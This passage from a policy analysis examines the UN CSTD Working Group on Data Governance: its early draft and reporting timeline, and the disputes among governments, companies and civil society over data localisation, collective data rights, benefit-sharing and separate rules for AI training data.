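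The zero draft has four chapters, but in June 2026 it was still at a very early stage and members were far from consensus, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in June 2026* (2026). Data4SDGs quotes one sentence of the draft about AI, which states that the governance of data and of AI needs coordination because AI systems depend on "data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability". Provenance is therefore on the group's agenda, but that sentence is far from the standard in Recommendation 6 because it does not specify what a provenance record should contain or who should keep it.

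Data4SDGs, whose representative Claire Melamed is the group's other vice-chair, wanted the group to go further. In its brief to members, the network proposed common expectations for documenting where data came from and how it had changed, and recognition of data trusts as a way to control data collectively. It also wanted separate rules for training data and for the prompts people type into a finished model, because a company can delete a stored prompt far more easily than it can remove information from a trained model. These proposals are not in the draft, but they would cover much of Recommendation 6.

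### Has the group reported to the General Assembly?

The final draft was due on 31 August 2026, according to DENIC, but UNCTAD scheduled two later meetings to prepare the report, on 8–9 September (*7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*) and 4–5 November. It is unclear whether the working group has adopted a report or sent one to the General Assembly. The latest clear evidence of its progress is from June 2026, when it had an early draft and no consensus.

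The group may still be within its deadline. In paragraph 48, governments asked for a report "by no later than the eighty-first session", which opened in September 2026 and runs until September 2027. Digital Watch's *Decoding the UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance online series* (2025) gives the deadline as September 2026. Members asked for clarification in autumn 2025. The options were to send a final report through the CSTD's spring 2026 meeting, in time for the opening of the session, or to wait for the CSTD's 2027 meeting.

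The first of these did not happen. In April 2026 the CSTD heard an update from Patriota. Only India, Burkina Faso and the commission's Gender Advisory Board responded. The commission then put the group's progress report on the agenda for its next session, on 19–23 April 2027. The same item had been on the 2026 agenda, so the 2027 listing doesn't prove that the report will be late, but it allows for a delay.

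The group also does not have to deliver much. In paragraph 48, governments only "encourage" it to report, and the CSTD's draft resolution of April 2026 calls for a report on "the progress made". A short account of the meetings and the remaining disagreements might satisfy that wording, even without a recommendation on training data.

Governments will have further opportunities to take up the idea in 2027. Data governance is the main theme of the CSTD's April session, and UNCTAD's *Non-Official Documents* lists written contributions from India, Indonesia, Latvia, Peru and Portugal in August 2026. The Compact is also due for review in 2027. In *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, Schoemaker (2026), who leads work on digital technologies at the UN University's Centre for Policy Research, warns that a little-noticed procedural decision about the review's scope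 could do much to determine the UN's role in governing technology. Schoemaker thinks the decision may be made before a new Secretary-General takes office on 1 January 2027. A broad review would allow governments to add commitments on training data that they left out in 2024, while a narrow one might cover only how well they have kept existing promises.

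## Where do governments, companies and civil society disagree?

The Working Group started slowly, partly because its members disagreed about its purpose. Carl Gahnberg of the Internet Society, speaking on a panel that Digital Watch transcribed, said that members had arrived with different ideas of what data governance covers. They needed two meetings to agree on terms of reference that many had hoped to finish in one afternoon. They also disagree about how freely data should cross borders, who should gain from it and whether AI needs rules of its own.

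### Should the UN set principles for data?

At the first meeting, in May 2025, the United States argued that governing data is a job for sovereign states. It wanted the group to help governments share information and build skills instead of writing universal principles, according to Digital Watch. It also opposed any reference to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

There are good reasons for this position. Countries weigh privacy against growth and security differently, and voters can replace a national legislature but not a UN working group. Voluntary principles can also become hard to refuse if funders or trading partners require them. Training for officials, however, is useful even if governments never agree on principles.

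Canada, Switzerland, Indonesia, Brazil, Ecuador and Austria were among those that wanted to keep the Compact's language on equity, inclusion and the development goals. The Gambia and civil society members also wanted the terms to mention data stewardship and remedies for imbalances of power. Governments had, after all, agreed to the Compact only eight months earlier, and it lists principles among the subjects the group may address. National law also has limited reach, so a Gambian court may be unable to do much if a developer abroad misuses a Gambian patient's records. A UN principle could encourage other governments to pass laws that help such patients, though it would not help them directly.

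The July 2025 compromise only referred to paragraph 48 of the Compact, which let both sides keep their reading of the mandate. The United States had wanted even summaries of dissent to require consensus, which would have given every member a veto over them, but the group adopted the chair's notes instead.

It is unclear whether the United States has changed its position in the group since then. Two UN votes on AI, neither about data rules, suggest that it still distrusts international AI rules. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before, and warned of "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The General Assembly later approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN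 General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, and did so over US objections, according to the headline of the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

In a much closer vote on 25 November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development issues, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It also calls for technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity and stronger "digital sovereignty", according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи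 ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

Neither account mentions rules on training data, and most recorded objections were about other things. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Russia's representative, Dmitry Chumakov, said some states had criticised the draft's emphasis on open-source software, and that Russia had removed the most contested passages. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before talks there had begun. That process was probably the review of the Compact, since the second Global Dialogue is meant to contribute to it, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Chumakov thought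 some opponents disliked the priority the draft gave to developing countries and its concern about a few companies and states controlling the technology.

The vote is therefore a poor guide to positions on data. In May 2025 Brazil, Canada and Switzerland had all defended the Compact's language against the United States. In November 2026 Brazil voted for the Russian draft, according to Парламентская газета's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026), while Canada and Switzerland opposed it. The vote also doesn't show a general rejection of UN work on digital policy. The UN Secretariat's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) shows that the same committee had adopted a text on information technology for sustainable development a year earlier, by 174 votes to two. But the Working Group has members from both sides of the November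 vote and needs consensus, so a dispute over the Compact's review could easily affect the group's report.

Research could show whether voluntary UN principles change national laws, for example by comparing data laws before and after governments endorse such principles. It couldn't settle who should have the authority to write the principles, which is largely a question of power.

### How freely should data cross borders?

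Members of the Working Group disagree about whether governments should be free to impose data localisation laws. Under such a law, a shop in Colombia that stores its orders with a foreign cloud service would have to keep the data, or at least a copy, on servers in Colombia.

*Why a cross-track approach is necessary* (Gurumurthy, 2026) compares the submissions on this question. Gurumurthy works at IT for Change, an Indian civil society organisation, and favours national control of data, but she also summarises the arguments for open data flows. Canada supports "data free flow with trust", meaning that data should move freely as long as privacy and security safeguards are in place. In trade agreements, it seeks binding bans on both data localisation requirements and restrictions on data flows, with exceptions for security and other public policy aims.

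The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues that countries can have both open data flows and national control. It says governments can recognise each other's data protection laws as good enough, so that a company doesn't have to prove its compliance again in every country. Other supporters of open flows cite forecasts by the OECD and the World Trade Organization that open data rules would raise global output. Gahnberg argues that the internet was built as a single global network, and that forced localisation makes the network less efficient and less secure.

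Gurumurthy replies that a forecast of total output does not show who receives the gains. In her account, people and public services in poorer countries produce data, and foreign companies with more money and computing power turn it into AI systems that they sell back. A government that has agreed not to restrict data exports cannot keep the data for local firms or bargain for a share. Indonesia and Tanzania also want time to build their own infrastructure before opening up fully. Gurumurthy would exclude data flows from trade negotiations. The exceptions Canada relies on do not reassure her, because they follow the model of older agreements on goods and services. Daniel Rangel of the advocacy group Rethink Trade argues that such exceptions do not guarantee a country's right to regulate.

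Canada concedes part of her case, writing that compatible rules may at first help large companies more than small ones because large companies can better afford the legal work. But keeping data in the country does not provide chips or engineers. A local start-up may pay more for storage, and hospital records that a foreign developer could have used may go unused. Unused data is one of the problems the Advisory Body wanted to solve.

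Part of this disagreement is empirical. Economists could compare similar countries with and without localisation laws to see what happened to cloud prices, investment and the number of local AI firms. The results would not settle how much growth a country should give up for control over its data.

Linnet Taylor, an academic who made a submission to the group, warned that people use the word "sovereignty" with very different meanings. In its submission, Iran calls for respect for countries' sovereignty over their data, whereas Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, wants protection for Indigenous communities that does not depend on individual consent. These aims can conflict. A law requiring data to be kept in the country may protect citizens from a foreign company but also make it easier for their own government to monitor them.

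There is more agreement on technical interoperability. UNESCO's submission recommends federated systems, in which each country keeps its own data but connects it to other countries' data, with different levels of access for different users. For example, three countries could record soil and crop data in the same format, answer approved questions from researchers in all three and still refuse to export records of individual farms. The African Union's data policy likewise tries to combine regional data flows with national sovereignty.

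Agreement breaks down over legal interoperability, which would make it easier to comply with several countries' laws at once. Derechos Digitales fears that a divided world could agree only on a weak minimum, and that the countries profiting most from data would write it. It calls this a "race to the bottom", the same phrase the Advisory Body had used to warn of what would happen without a global framework. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data (Data4SDGs) is closer to the Advisory Body. It warns that developers may train their models wherever protection is weakest, though it names none that has done so.

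Both fears could be justified, because a common minimum can work in two ways. If countries may add stricter conditions, the minimum raises protection where it is weakest without lowering it elsewhere. If they must let data leave as soon as the recipient meets the minimum, it also limits what stricter countries can demand. A government that wants open flows has good reason to prefer the second arrangement, since the first leaves companies facing different rules in each country.

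### Who should gain from data?

Suppose 10,000 farmers enter their harvests in an app, and the company behind it works out which fertiliser suits each type of soil. If one farmer withholds her record, the company loses little and can still predict her harvest from her neighbours' records. Her right to refuse therefore gives her hardly any bargaining power, even though the farmers' records are valuable together.

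Gurumurthy considers individual consent inadequate, mainly because, she argues, data comes from social life and public systems. She therefore wants communities and societies to have rights in it alongside individuals. Communities could demand fair representation in a data set or opt out of it, and countries could steer how their data contributes to development. She would also narrow the trade secret protection that lets companies keep data sets to themselves. Users of a shared data commons would have to make their reuse of the data traceable and return some of its value to the public. She does not think free access is enough, because those with the most computing power can do the most with free data. Her proposals go well beyond the Advisory Body's framework, which would create no new data rights.

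Other submissions support parts of her argument. ETC Group, which campaigns on technology and farming, says that platform owners capture much of the value of agricultural data, partly by turning it into financial products such as carbon credits. UNICEF wants data collectors to ask communities which uses they would accept and what they need in return. *Inputs to UN CSTD Working Group on Data Governance at All Levels* (February 2026), from the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, concerns ways for data's economic and social benefits to reach the people and countries of the Global South more equitably.

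Collective rights raise the question of who speaks for the group. Some of the 10,000 farmers may want to sell their data while others want to keep it from the company, and measurement can't settle whether a village's majority should be able to bind everyone else. Iran's submission describes collective data as belonging to a country's whole population, which could strengthen the government's claim to it more than the farmers'. Narrower trade secret protection might also give companies less reason to collect and clean data, though researchers can measure that effect.

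Finland agrees that a few platforms have gained control of markets, but it would give individuals more control over their data. A farmer could then take her records to a competing app, which would make it easier for competitors to enter the market. This would not give farmers a say over what the company behind the original app has already learned from their combined records.

Business submissions put more weight on growth. According to Gurumurthy, who cites the International Chamber of Commerce, Microsoft and the Japanese company NTT Data, they argue that once countries have compatible privacy rules, data can circulate, and trade and innovation will spread the benefits. She disagrees with them, so her summary may not fully represent their views. A company could also argue that harvest records earn nothing until someone has cleaned them, built a product and risked its failure. If every community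 could claim a share of the profit, a large company could probably afford the negotiations, but a start-up might give up. The farmers could answer that there would be no product without their records, and that they had no real chance to negotiate a price.

Returning benefits in forms other than money could narrow this gap. ODET, the UN's digital office, suggests training and access to shared resources. The app company could, for instance, give the farmers its fertiliser advice for free. Nobody would then have to trace profits to individual data sets, which is difficult, but the farmers would depend on the company for as long as they wanted the advice.

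The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data calls attention to the workers who label and clean data for AI, whom most of these proposals overlook. Many have short contracts and low, irregular pay, and content moderators spend long periods looking at distressing material. The Partnership wants developers to disclose these working conditions and wants minimum standards for such work. It also argues that communities and states need a way to bring claims across borders so that they can enforce a right to benefits.

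Better data on prices, wages and profits would show how unequally the gains are divided. Whether people who supplied data deserve more than they agreed to accept is a moral question. How the gains are divided will also depend on bargaining power, because a government or a large archive can withhold its data from a developer much more effectively than one farmer can.

### Does training data need rules of its own?

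The final dispute is whether general data principles are enough for AI. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data argues that they are not, mainly because training can make misuse hard to undo. It distinguishes training data from inference data, which a finished model processes while people use it.

The Partnership wants different rules for each type of data on transfer, storage, reuse, correction and deletion, because of cases like this one. A clinic might use a foreign AI service to summarise patients' notes, which are then inference data. The contract can require the provider to delete the notes after 30 days, and the provider can do so. But if the provider uses them to train its next model, information from the notes may stay in that model and pass into later versions. A patient may also have a right to erasure at home while the provider operates under a law that gives her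 none.

The Partnership also wants rules for synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Models can get worse if developers repeatedly train them on other models' output, and synthetic data can hide that a group is missing from the original records. Privacy law does little about these problems, since synthetic data need not describe any real person. The Partnership proposes clear labels and provenance records.

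One can also argue for relying on general principles. The Partnership itself accepts that many of the principles the Working Group has identified apply at every stage of AI development. A rule limiting data to the purpose for which it was collected would already stop the provider from training on the clinic's notes without permission. The boundary between the two types of data is also unstable, because a prompt becomes training data as soon as a company decides to reuse it for training. Space is limited too, as Renata Ávila, who helps lead the group's work on interoperability, expected its report to the General Assembly to be very short and recalled a limit of under 30 pages, according to Digital Watch. Governments that want to avoid overlapping UN processes could also argue that AI belongs with the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

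The Partnership's argument for separate rules is most convincing for remedies. A general principle can forbid a company from training a model on patients' notes, but once a model has learned from them, it is unclear what an instruction to delete the data requires. Separate rules are less necessary for consent or provenance, because the same basic duties can cover both a hospital database and a training set.

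Engineers could settle part of this dispute by finding an efficient and reliable way to remove a record's influence from a trained model. If others then tried and failed to recover the information, there would be less need to treat training data differently. The choice of forum is more political. Companies and civil society groups have seats in the Working Group but no vote in the General Assembly, so they would probably lose influence if training data moved to a process that the Assembly controls. Taylor argued in her submission that the Working Group should consider the AI economy in any case, because demand for training data determines who wants data systems to be compatible, and on what terms.
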